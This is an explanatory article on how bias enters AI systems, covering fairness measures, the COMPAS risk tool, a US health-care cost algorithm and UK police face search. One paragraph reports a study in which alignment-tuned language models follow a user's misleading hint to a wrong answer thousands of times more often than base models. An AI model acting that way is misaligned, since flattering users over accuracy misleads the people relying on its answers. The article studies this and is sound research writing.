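# How bias enters AI systems in training and use, and how later changes alter it

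## What bias means, where it enters and how it is measured

An artificial intelligence (AI) system is biased when its errors, decisions or answers differ systematically between groups of people, or lean toward some viewpoints, in a way the task does not justify. Most AI systems use machine learning. Engineers give a program many examples instead of writing the rules by hand, and the program adjusts its internal numbers until its outputs match the recorded answers. The resulting model then handles new cases. Banks use models to score loan applicants, and employers use them to sort résumés, while language models such as ChatGPT answer questions on almost any subject.

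Austria's public employment service used an algorithm to score job seekers on their prospects. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) describes how it systematically gave lower scores to women, older people and disabled people, which reduced their access to support programmes. These scores could still be accurate forecasts if employers discriminate against the same people. Statistics can't settle whether that accuracy would excuse the scores, which is one reason to use the word "bias" carefully.

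### Three meanings of one word

Hellström, Dignum and Bensch (2020), in *Bias in Machine Learning*, surveyed the research literature and found that "bias" is used in many senses, some of which contradict each other. In law and in the news, it means prejudice, a judgement that does not weigh the facts impartially. Applied to AI, this sense of the word refers to an unfair difference between groups.

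In statistics, bias has a narrower meaning, which is an estimator's average estimate minus the true value. A bathroom scale that reads two kilos too heavy on average is biased in this sense, even if the error is the same for everyone. Conversely, a risk score can be right on average across a population because its overestimates for one group cancel out its underestimates for another.

Bias also has an older technical meaning in machine learning, which Hellström and colleagues trace to a 1980 paper by the computer scientist Tom Mitchell. Infinitely many functions fit any finite set of examples perfectly, and most of them merely memorise the examples. A learner therefore needs built-in assumptions, its *inductive bias*, to choose among these functions, and would be useless without any. *Machine Decisions and Human Consequences* (2018) gives the example of a spam filter restricted to weighted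 sums of word frequencies. A learner with too few assumptions fits the noise in its data, while one with too many fits nothing well.

From here on, "bias" means the unfair difference. Bias in the technical senses still matters as a cause, since an assumption that fits one group's data can fit another's badly.

### The path from data to a working model

*A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (Suresh and Guttag, 2021) identifies seven places where harm can enter a machine-learning system. It begins with an imaginary medical researcher whose heart-attack detector misses more cases in women than in men. Her data held too few women, so the model improves when she adds more records of women and retrains it. A colleague tries the same fix on a hiring model that rarely recommends women, but it doesn't help. His labels, the recorded answers that the model learns to predict, were ratings by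 people who had marked women down, and adding more of these ratings repeats the fault.

*Historical bias* can exist before any data is collected, because accurate data can reflect an unequal world. *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019), an earlier version of the framework, uses image search as an example. Women made up 5% of Fortune 500 chief executives in 2018, and a search for "CEO" that reproduced this share would be accurate but might still do harm. *Representation bias* enters during collection, when the sample includes too little data from some group. About 45% of the pictures in ImageNet, a standard set of 1.2 million labelled images, came from the United States and 1% from China. Models trained on it were markedly worse at recognising a "bridegroom" in pictures from Pakistan or India.

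Bias can also enter at the next stage, labelling. Developers often want to predict something they cannot record directly, so they use a proxy label, as when a health-care algorithm predicted cost instead of illness. *Measurement bias* arises when the proxy represents the intended target poorly, or less well for some groups than for others. For example, arrests are a proxy for crime, but where police patrol minority neighbourhoods more heavily, the same conduct leads to more arrests there.

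Training adjusts a model's settings to minimize its average error on the examples. Using a single model for everybody can produce *aggregation bias* if the same input means different things in different groups. Researchers who studied Twitter posts by gang-involved young people in Chicago found that phrases that seemed aggressive were lyrics by a local rapper. A general-purpose language tool would misread them. *Learning bias* comes from the training method. One privacy technique limits how much any example can reveal, but this also weakens the influence of rare examples, so accuracy falls most for groups that supply few examples.

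Developers next test the model on data they held back, and often on public benchmarks. *Evaluation bias* occurs when the benchmark does not represent the people the model will serve. Dark-skinned women made up 7.4% of one common set of face images and 4.4% of another, so a system could perform badly on them with little effect on its overall score.

A trained model usually outputs a score, which someone has to turn into a decision. In the simplest method, which Baumann describes, everyone above a fixed threshold gets one outcome and everyone else gets the other. This step can itself favour one group. Hellström and colleagues describe a loan system that approves an applicant only when the model's prediction is sufficiently certain. Less data normally means less certainty, so members of a group with little data are refused more often, even when the prediction favours approval. *Deployment bias*,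 the last of the seven, is a mismatch between a model's purpose and its actual use. For example, courts have used tools built to predict reoffending to help set the length of sentences.

After deployment, developers may train the model further on new examples, compress it to run on cheaper hardware, or replace it altogether. The model's decisions can also shape the data for the next version. An error rate measured before any of these steps may not hold afterward.

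### What the list leaves out for language models

Suresh and Guttag mainly had in mind a model with one task, one label and one population of users. A language model has no single task, label or user population, and its developers build it in stages, each with its own data and objective.

In *pre-training*, the model is trained to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing. *Fine-tuning* trains that model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, typically prompts paired with good answers. In *preference training*, human raters compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers use many of these choices to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers people will prefer. The language model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the language model to raise its scores. Because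 this process trains the language model to match the raters' preferences, *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (2026) argues that the training record should state who the raters were, how the developer chose them and how far they agreed.

One could class the raters under measurement bias, and Suresh and Guttag mention compression under learning bias. But their seven sources include no entry for the standing instructions an operator gives a model at the time of use, or for a provider that replaces a model but keeps its name.

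Anthis, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs*, argue that the usual fairness frameworks break down for large language models (LLMs). A bank can delete the "gender" column from its loan data, but in running text such details are mixed in with everything else. In their example, a woman called Alice finds a trip to South America easy because of her Portuguese upbringing, and deleting her national origin would also delete the reason the trip went well. Measures that compare groups need a defined decision and a defined population, but a general-purpose model serves countless combinations of the two. Combining fair components also does not guarantee a fair system. Anthis and colleagues conclude that such models cannot achieve general fairness, even on a single nontrivial measure. Their argument applies to blanket guarantees of fairness, not to tests of one model in one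 use, which they recommend.

When a language model acquires a bias during training seems to depend on the bias. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested more than 780 snapshots of models at different points in their training. They used pairs of sentences such as "Italy is known for being full of lazy people" and the same sentence with "diligent", and measured how often a model gave the stereotyped version the higher probability. A model that favoured neither version overall would score 50%. In a model with a billion adjustable numbers, the score rose most steeply within the first 7% of pre-training, and later stages changed the overall score little. Ten training runs that differed only in their random starting point ended within 4 percentage points of each other overall, but more than 19 points apart on stereotypes about physical appearance.

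Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, found nearly the opposite for a different fault, the tendency to follow a misleading hint. They took multiple-choice questions that a model answered correctly and added a cue toward a wrong answer, such as a user's remark that the answer must be C. The pre-trained version of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B followed the cue 11 times, and the version after fine-tuning and preference training followed it about 5,950 times. Three other model families showed the same pattern. In the fifth, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, the pre-trained version followed the cue more often than the tuned one, possibly because its pre-training data already included text from tuned models.

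Both studies used fairly small models, none above 13 billion parameters. Yahia and colleagues also measured the probabilities of ready-made sentences rather than what a finished chatbot writes to a user. Still, the contrast is large enough to rule out any single answer to where a language model's bias comes from.

### Why skewed data produces unequal errors

Representation bias has a simple arithmetic behind it. Suppose 90% of the training examples come from group A and 10% from group B, and training can end in either of two models. A lopsided model errs on 4% of group A and 20% of group B. An even model errs on 6% and 8%. Their average errors are:

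- lopsided model: 0.9 × 4% + 0.1 × 20% = 5.6%
- even model: 0.9 × 6% + 0.1 × 8% = 6.2%

Even with no prejudice in the calculation, training that minimises average error picks the lopsided model, which fails group B five times as often as group A. In a thousand cases, it makes 18 fewer errors on group A and 12 more on group B than the alternative, and the average reflects only the net reduction of six.

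If group B supplied more than one in seven training examples, the even model would have the lower average and training would produce it. Developers can get the same effect by giving each example from group B more weight. Both remedies work only if the labels are sound, which is why extra data helped the heart-attack detector but not the hiring model.

Small numbers cause a second problem, because even a perfectly drawn sample contains few members of a small group, which leaves the model less evidence to learn from about them. Suresh and Guttag give the example of a medical dataset of adults aged 18 to 40 in which perhaps 5% are pregnant. Overall accuracy hides both problems. The 94.4% accuracy a developer might report for the lopsided model is correct, but the 20% error rate shows up only in subgroup performance, meaning error rates computed separately for each group.

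### Four measures on one table

An error can run in two directions, and the people affected seldom mind both equally. The standard illustration is COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores criminal defendants in the United States on their risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, from 2013 and 2014, and checked who faced new charges within two years. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* gives these counts, with medium and high scores together as "flagged":

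| | Not flagged, did not reoffend | Flagged, did not reoffend | Not flagged, reoffended | Flagged, reoffended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black defendants (3,696) | 990 | 805 | 532 | 1,369 |
| White defendants (2,454) | 1,139 | 349 | 461 | 505 |

The **selection rate** is the share of a group that the system picks out, such as the applicants a hiring system recommends. Here, the system flags 59% of Black defendants and 35% of white defendants. The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. The "four-fifths rule" in US employment practice applies to this ratio.

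The **false positive rate** is the share of people who did not reoffend whom the tool flagged. It is 45% for Black defendants (805 out of 1,795) and 23% for white defendants (349 out of 1,488). The **false negative rate** is the share of reoffenders whom the tool missed. It is 28% for Black defendants and 48% for white defendants.

**Calibration** compares people with the same score, rather than the same outcome. A score is calibrated across groups if people with the same score reoffend equally often, whatever their group. When scores are reduced to two levels, flagged and not flagged, 63% of flagged Black defendants and 59% of flagged white defendants reoffended. Among those not flagged, 35% of Black defendants and 29% of white defendants did. These rates are much closer between groups than the error rates are. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, found COMPAS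 approximately calibrated on the full ten-point scale.

*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found a processing mistake in the data that raised the overall reoffending rate from 36% to 45%. The mistake barely changed the false positive and false negative rates, but it did affect the share of flagged people who reoffended. A more serious problem is that every number in the table is based on recorded offences, which reflect uneven policing.

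### Why the measures cannot all be equal

ProPublica called COMPAS biased because of the unequal error rates. Northpointe, the company behind the tool, replied that a flag was about equally likely to be correct for both groups. Both calculations were accurate, but no adjustment to the tool could have met both standards of fairness.

Chouldechova's explanation takes one equation. Let *p* be a group's base rate, the share who reoffend. The tool catches all of them except the false negatives, so correct flags make up *p* × (1 − FNR) of the group, where FNR is the false negative rate. Let PPV be the share of flags that are correct. Then each correct flag comes with (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Dividing the wrong flags by the people who did not reoffend gives the false positive rate:

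FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

In the Broward data, the base rate is 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. Suppose an engineer rebuilt the tool so that, in both groups, 60% of its flags were correct and it missed 35% of reoffenders. Under the equation, the false positive rates would then have to be about 45% for Black defendants and 28% for white defendants, solely because the base rates differ.

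Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a version of this result for scores without a threshold. They set three conditions. In each group, a score must match the actual rate of reoffending, so that seven in ten people with a score of 0.7 reoffend. Reoffenders must have the same average score in both groups, and so must people who do not reoffend. All three conditions can hold only if prediction is perfect or both groups reoffend at the same rate.

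The proof is short. If scores match the actual rates of reoffending in each group, a group's average score equals its base rate *p*. Let *x* be the average score of reoffenders and *y* that of everyone else, and suppose each is the same in both groups. Then *px* + (1 − *p*)*y* = *p*. For this to hold at two different values of *p*, *x* must be 1 and *y* must be 0, which is perfect prediction. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that even almost meeting the three conditions requires almost perfect prediction or almost equal base rates. The result applies equally to a judge who estimates risks without a computer.

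When base rates differ between groups, a tool also cannot have both equal error rates and equal selection rates across them. The only exception is a tool that flags reoffenders and everyone else equally often, which means it predicts nothing.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* describes how philosophers disagree about what makes an algorithm fair. Brian Hedden holds that calibration is the only statistical criterion necessary for fairness, because without it the same score would be different evidence for different people. Lily Hu answers that a score calibrated for Black and white defendants will still be miscalibrated for some other division of the same people unless it predicts perfectly. Seth Lazar and Jake Stone instead consider whether a model is less accurate for a disadvantaged group when a reasonable effort could improve it.

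The theorem means that "the tool is unbiased" is an incomplete claim until somebody names the measure. It doesn't show that COMPAS was fair, or that errors are acceptable when better data or better labels would remove them. Different groups may also prefer different measures. Suresh and Guttag point out that police may care most about not missing anyone dangerous, while the people they police may care most about false alarms.

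### When the data in use differ from the data in training

All these measures describe how a model behaves on a particular set of people. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. Suresh and Guttag note that records from Boston may not represent people in Indianapolis, and that thirty-year-old records from Boston may not represent people in Boston today.

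Shift especially harms a model that relies on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data without being a real sign of it. Hellström and colleagues give the example of a snowmobile detector. If every training picture of a snowmobile also contains snow, the detector may learn to look for snow and then miss a snowmobile in a garage. They also report a comparison of six common image datasets in which performance fell, on average, by more than half when researchers tested a model on a dataset it wasn't trained on.

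A change in base rates can change what a result means, even if the model's error rates stay the same. For example, a diagnostic model might miss 30% of sick patients and wrongly flag 20% of healthy ones. In a specialist clinic where 500 of 1,000 patients are sick, it would flag 350 sick people and 100 healthy ones, so 78% of its flags would be correct. In a screening programme where 100 of 1,000 people are sick, the same model with the same threshold would flag 70 sick people and 180 healthy ones, so only 28% of its flags would be correct.

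## A health-care algorithm trained to predict cost

The best-documented case of a faulty proxy label comes from American hospitals. Many run "high-risk care management" programmes, which give people with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses, extra appointments and help coordinating their treatment. Places are expensive, so hospitals and insurers use commercial software to score patients and prioritise those with the highest scores. By industry estimates, such tools score roughly 200 million people in the United States each year.

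In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one of the largest of these tools. Outside researchers can usually see only a commercial model's outputs, but this team also had the inputs, the label and the patients' later medical records, so they could trace the bias to its cause.

### Equal scores, unequal illness

The records covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary-care patients, all insured, at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The algorithm computed each year's score from the previous year's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medicines and costs. It did not use race as an input. Patients who scored above the 97th percentile were automatically put forward for the programme. For patients above the 55th percentile, doctors received background information and considered whether the programme would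 help.

Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score, so the score did not measure need. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic illnesses and White patients had 3.8. Obermeyer and colleagues also compared test results, because a count of illnesses reveals little about their severity. At the same score, Black patients had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes, worse kidney function and worse anaemia. Based on earlier medical research, the difference in diabetes severity alone implies a 30% difference in death rates.

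The same comparison on cost shows almost no gap. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. The tool was therefore well calibrated for cost, which it was trained to predict, and a hospital that checked only its cost predictions would have found nothing wrong.

Both results hold because hospitals and insurers spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost $1,801 less a year. The gap was still $1,144 when patients were also matched on their particular illnesses. Black patients had less surgery and fewer specialist visits, but more emergency visits and dialysis. Average total cost did not show these differences, because it was 12% higher for Black patients, who had 58% more chronic illnesses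 than White patients.

Insurance doesn't remove every barrier to care. A patient may have no transport, or be unable to leave work or children for an appointment. Trust also affects whether patients accept care. In an experiment cited by Obermeyer and colleagues, Black patients randomly assigned to a Black doctor accepted more of the recommended preventive care than those assigned to a White doctor.

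### Why more data does not help

The mechanism fits on one line:

label = need − access gap

A patient's need is what their care would cost with full access, and the access gap is the cost of the care they don't receive. Suppose the gap is zero in group A and $2,000 in group B, and the programme takes everyone with a predicted cost of at least $10,000. A patient from group A who needs $10,500 of care gets a place, but a patient from group B who needs $11,500 of care will cost only $9,500, so she doesn't get a place if the model predicts her cost accurately.

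Suppose the developer has few records, and the model's predictions for patients like her vary around $9,500 with a standard deviation of $500. About 16% of these patients will land above the threshold by chance. With a hundred times as many records, the standard deviation shrinks to about $50, and practically none of them will. The extra records make the prediction of her cost more precise, but they don't include the $2,000 of care she didn't get, so they only make her exclusion more certain.

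Leaving race out of the inputs did not prevent this, because last year's spending and procedures already reflect the access gap. With two groups of equal size, a model given only how ill people were would instead predict need minus $1,000 for everyone. That cost forecast is $1,000 too low for group A and $1,000 too high for group B, but it ranks all patients correctly by need. The damage therefore depends on the inputs as well as the label.

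### What relabelling achieved

Obermeyer and colleagues first estimated the size of the problem with a simulation. They swapped the White patient just above the threshold with the Black patient just below it if the Black patient had more chronic illnesses, and repeated this until the two patients at the margin were equally ill. With the threshold at the 97th percentile, the share of selected patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

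The rise to 46.5% came from a simulation that did not retrain the algorithm. The simulation used the illnesses patients turned out to have, which no model knows in advance, and it never brought in a sick White patient from below the threshold. People often misread this result. For example, Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, write that replacing cost with a closer measure of need would have produced the rise.

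The team used a different experiment to estimate the effect of changing the label. They trained three models on two-thirds of the hospital's data, excluding race, and tested them on the remaining third. The models differed only in the label they were trained to predict. The table describes the patients whom each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

| Label | Black share of this group | Share of all costs | Share of all avoidable costs | Share of all active chronic illnesses |
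|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% |
| Number of active chronic illnesses | 26.7% | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% |

Training the model to predict illness instead of total cost nearly doubled the share of selected patients who were Black. It also made the model somewhat worse at finding expensive patients, which matters to a hospital that mainly wants to save money. However, Obermeyer and colleagues point out that these programmes raise spending on primary care and mostly prevent the crises that put people in hospital. Predicting avoidable cost is closer to that purpose, and it also led to more Black patients being selected than predicting total cost did.

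The manufacturer then repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 insured patients across the country. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than White patients. The company and the researchers then replaced the label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost, keeping the same patients, inputs and training process. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%.

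A hospital could instead have kept the cost score and set a different threshold for each group, so that equal shares qualified. In *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms*, Coots, Linn and colleagues (2024) use lung-cancer screening to explain why this can harm patients. In their data, 74% of Black and 62% of White people had a risk above 2%, the level at which screening is expected to do more good than harm. Lowering the Black share to 62% would require raising the threshold for Black people to about 2.6%, which would deny screening to some who would benefit. This argument depends on sound risk estimates. The estimates in the care-management case were not sound, which is a reason to fix the score before debating whether equal shares should qualify.

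### Do doctors correct the score?

Obermeyer and colleagues did not name the algorithm's manufacturer. WIRED reported in 2019 that the evidence pointed to Optum, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth, whose product helped "manage more than 70 million lives". Another 2019 news report, in a public collection of AI failures called the AI Incident Database, named Optum as the developer. The company accepted the researchers' calculations but called their conclusion "misleading", saying that the cost model was one of many elements used to choose patients and that the doctor's expertise mattered most.

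The hospital's records allow a test of that defence. Of the patients who entered the programme, 19.2% were Black. Random selection among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and the difference is small enough to be chance. Choosing the patients with the most predicted illnesses at each score level would have given 26.9%. Doctors at this hospital therefore did little to correct the score, though they may have had little chance to, since eligibility rules also affected who got in.

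### Replications and a contrary result

*Understanding racial bias in health using the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey data* (2019) reports a similar bias in data from a nationally representative American survey. Models trained to predict high medical expenses reproduced it, and simple corrections reduced it considerably.

The main contrary result comes from a vendor's test of its own products. In *Testing Milliman Advanced Risk Adjuster models for racial bias*, Rode and Leida (2020) tested two of their company's cost-predicting scores on people in Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for those over 65. They compared 135,247 Black members with an equal number of White members of similar ages. In the top 3% of one model's scores, Black members had an average of 21.5 chronic conditions and White members had 21.7. Rode and Leida suggest that the models avoided bias partly because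 they do not use past costs as an input.

That explanation fits the mechanism, but Rode and Leida's figures suggest another. Across the whole sample, Black members had almost the same number of recorded conditions as White members (9.4 against 9.3) and cost about 7% more, so these data do not show the spending shortfall that caused the bias in the earlier study. Perhaps Medicare makes access to care more equal, or perhaps the shortfall is hidden because the conditions come from insurance claims. Rode and Leida acknowledge that their test misses undiagnosed illnesses, and they had no laboratory results to check against. Their result is therefore weak evidence that a cost label is safe elsewhere.

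There is better evidence that inputs matter. In *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) trained two models to predict future cost, using artificial records that the 2019 team had released to imitate the real ones. One model had 150 inputs. The other had 128, all about current health, without past costs or demographic details. At every programme size, the smaller model selected more of the patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the next year, and more Black patients. Obermeyer and co-authors therefore seem to have gone too far when they argued, in a handbook that followed the 2019 study, that a model aimed at a biased proxy will be biased "regardless of the input variables you include" (quoted in Charles Manski's *Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment*, 2021).

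Zanger-Tishler and colleagues use an example from policing to explain why a model can improve when it loses information. Suppose two people have the same number of past arrests, but one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. That person probably committed fewer offences, because offences there are more likely to lead to arrest, but is also more likely to be arrested again. Adding the neighbourhood to a model therefore improves its forecast of arrests but worsens its forecast of crime. The general rule is to leave out an input if, among people who are alike on the other inputs, it rises with the proxy (here, arrests) but falls with the true outcome (crime), or the reverse. In the health data, past spending and demographics correspond to the neighbourhood.

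Applying this rule requires some knowledge of the true outcome, which the developer lacks. Where a better label exists, using it is the more direct fix.

### Other labels have their own gaps

A count of chronic illnesses measures need better than cost does, but it includes only the illnesses doctors have diagnosed. *Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care* (2020) notes that diagnosis codes exist primarily for billing and can misclassify patients. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2023) examines a model that predicted whether a doctor had diagnosed a patient with diabetes. Its scores understated the risk of having diabetes, diagnosed or not, for every group, and especially for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients. If Black patients' illnesses also went unrecorded more often in the care-management data, the 26.7% in the table is still too low.

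Diagnosis records can also mislead a model. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* describes a stroke model in which colon-cancer screening, sinusitis and accidental injury helped to predict stroke. These have no real bearing on stroke, but they identify people who use a lot of health care.

One alternative is to predict the benefit of treatment, since the programmes exist to help people and the sickest patients may not be the ones they help most. Obermeyer and colleagues acknowledge that hospitals assume the sickest patients benefit most. A model that predicts benefit still needs a way to measure it. Coots and colleagues discuss models that rank people for lung-cancer screening by the years of life it would add. Black Americans have shorter average life expectancies, which researchers attribute to conditions such as income and place of residence, so such a model risks giving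 them lower priority because of those conditions.

The access gap affects all of these labels, but to different degrees. Laboratory results are a useful check on diagnoses because they measure the body directly, although they exist only for patients whose doctors ordered the test.

### What happened to the algorithm

On 25 October 2019, the day after the study appeared online, New York's financial and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth's chief executive. They told the company to show that the algorithm was not racially biased or stop using it (Becker's Hospital Review, *New York investigates UnitedHealth algorithm after racial bias claims*). In the letter, they called discriminatory results unlawful "whether intentional or not" (Fox 5 NY, *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm*).

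Obermeyer and colleagues were working with the manufacturer, unpaid, and hoped to put better health labels into a future version. There seems to be no published outcome of New York's inquiry and no independent measurement of the score that hospitals use today. The 84% reduction comes from a test on the manufacturer's data, and whether patients ever benefited from it is unknown.

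## Police face search in the United Kingdom

The care-management algorithm was biased because its label was faulty. Face recognition has an unusually sound label, since two photographs either show the same person or they don't, but its errors can still affect some groups much more than others. British police use it to search the Police National Database, which holds about 19 million custody photographs. They run around 25,000 searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of tests on the system. An officer submits a picture of an unknown person, perhaps from a security camera or a doorbell camera, and the software returns the custody photographs that most resemble it. Police call this *retrospective* facial recognition, to distinguish it from live cameras that scan passers-by.

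### How a face search works

A neural network turns each photograph into a list of numbers. During training, developers give the network many photographs of the same people and adjust it until pictures of one person produce similar lists and pictures of different people produce dissimilar ones. In a search, the software computes the list for the submitted picture, called the *probe*, and compares it with the stored list for every photograph in the database, giving each photograph a similarity score. The software returns the highest-scoring photographs, leaving out any that score below a threshold if the operator has set one.

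A search can miss a person who is in the database, or return a stranger when the person is not there. The false positive rate here is the share of searches for people outside the database that return at least one candidate. A false positive usually puts at risk someone with an old custody photograph, who now appears to be a suspect, rather than the person in the probe image.

If the training images include few Black women, the network has few examples from which to learn to tell them apart, and their lists of numbers may be closer together. Two different women from that group will then tend to get a higher score than two different people from a group with many training images. A small difference in average scores can cause a very large difference in false positives, because only the most extreme scores pass the threshold.

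Suppose strangers' scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.08, averaging 0.36 in group A and 0.44 in group B. A threshold of 0.80 is 5.5 standard deviations above group A's average but only 4.5 above group B's. The chance *q* that a given stranger passes is about 1 in 53 million in group A and 1 in 290,000 in group B. If a database holds *N* strangers from the same group as the probe, and their scores are independent, then:

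false positive rate = 1 − (1 − *q*)^*N*

With 30,000 such strangers, the rate is 0.06% for group A and 9.7% for group B. By the same formula, a larger database produces more false positives at the same threshold.

For most commercial systems, this explanation is an inference. Cognitec, the German company whose algorithm searches the Police National Database, does not publish its training images, and outsiders can test only the outputs. Poor exposure of dark skin could also make the software rate different faces as more alike. The best indirect evidence for the role of training data comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tested 189 algorithms in *Demographic Effects* (2019). False positives were generally most common among West African, East African and East Asian people and least common among Eastern Europeans. But several algorithms developed in China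 had low false positive rates for East Asian faces, as one would expect if they had been trained on more of these faces.

Even the top-performing facial recognition system of March 2025 had a false positive rate 358 times as high among West African women over 65 as among Eastern European men between 35 and 50. The figure is from the Federation of American Scientists, as cited in *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by CaraComp, which sells face-comparison software.

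### What the laboratory measured

The Home Office commissioned the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, to test the Cognitec algorithm. The laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports the results. The laboratory used photographs of 401 volunteers (actors, extras and police cadets) to search a database of about 180,000 real custody photographs, with roughly 30,000 from each combination of three ethnic groups and two sexes. In 3,513 searches, the database also held another photograph of the volunteer. In 3,914 it did not, so any candidate above the threshold was a false positive.

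With no threshold, the correct person came first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. The table gives the results at five thresholds. The second column is the share of searches that found a person who was in the database, and the columns after it are false positive rates.

| Threshold | Person found | All | Asian women | Asian men | Black women | Black men | White women | White men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
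| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% | 9.9% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 20.9% | 15.8% | 38.5% | 6.2% | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 48.0% | 38.6% | 71.6% | 26.8% | 14.9% | 8.4% |

Press reports often cite the 9.9% false positive rate for Black women at a threshold of 0.80, which is about a hundred times the rate for white women. That ratio is unreliable because white women had almost no false positives at 0.80. At 0.70 the ratio falls to about five, but the gap between the two rates grows from 10 percentage points to 57. The test also included only 60 Black women, so their true rate at 0.80 could plausibly be from about 5% to 15%. The difference between Black women and Black men is still too large to be chance, which suggests that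 skin colour alone does not explain the errors. People in their twenties also had a higher false positive rate at 0.80 than those aged 42 and over, 5.2% against 0.1%.

At a threshold of 0.90 the false positives disappear, but the search still found some groups less reliably than others. Of the people who were in the database, it found 98% of those who were Asian, 91% of those who were white and 87% of those who were Black. For Black men the figure was only 83%. A missed match does little harm to the person missed, though it may matter to a victim who wants the case solved.

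These rates don't transfer directly to police work. The volunteers' photographs were mostly sharp and well framed, unlike much security footage. The test database also held equal numbers of people from each group, while arrest figures the laboratory cites for 2020 to 2022 include nearly 70 white men for every Black woman. If custody photographs follow the same pattern, white men have far more lookalikes in the real database, which would reduce the ratio between the groups' rates. But the real database is about a hundred times larger, so at a given threshold every group's rate is probably higher than in the test.

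Who gets wrongly listed also depends on whom the police search for. At a threshold of 0.70, with equal numbers of probes from each group, Black women made up 37% of the wrong top candidates and white men 4%. When the National Physical Laboratory weighted the probes to match arrest numbers, these shares became 9% and 29%. The share for Black women was still far above their 1% share of the arrests.

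### The threshold that police raised and restored

The Home Office received the first findings in March 2024, according to *Police: Biometrics* (2026), a written answer to Parliament by the minister Sarah Jones. Police chiefs learned of the bias that September. Internal documents cited in Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* show that the National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, then ordered a higher threshold that greatly reduced the bias. The share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that the searches now "returned results of limited benefit", and the council reversed its order the following month.

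It is unclear how many useful leads police lost under the higher threshold. In laboratory tests, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 reduced correct matches by about 7 percentage points, a much smaller fall than the one police saw. Either most of the lost leads pointed to the wrong people, or pictures from real investigations score so low that a strict threshold also removes many correct matches. Police could have found out which by following up a sample of the lost leads, but no such check seems to have been published.

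The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold is now in use, but the *Summary* suggests that it is low. It puts the success rate at the police's setting at over 99% when the right person is in the database. In the laboratory's results, only thresholds of about 0.80 or lower reach that level, and at those thresholds the false positive rate for Black women was 9.9% or more. The Home Office nevertheless described the bias as arising "in a limited set of circumstances". More recent figures also suggest a low threshold. According to CaraComp, inspectors counted 291,341 retrospective searches in the year to March 2026, and 74% of them returned at least one possible match.

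Few people outside government and the police could challenge the decision at the time. The Home Office published the test results in December 2025, more than a year after the reversal. The Information Commissioner's Office, which regulates the use of personal data, had learned of the bias only the week before it issued its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025). In the statement, its deputy commissioner called this "disappointing", given the office's regular contact with the Home Office and police.

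### How officers used the results

The Home Office's main defence is that people check every match. A trained operator compares the faces, an investigating officer reviews the result, and the police look for other evidence before they act. The laboratory did not test these checks, which could make the harm much smaller than the error rates suggest. However, the software passes on the strangers whose faces it rates as most similar to the suspect's, and a person may also struggle to tell them from the suspect.

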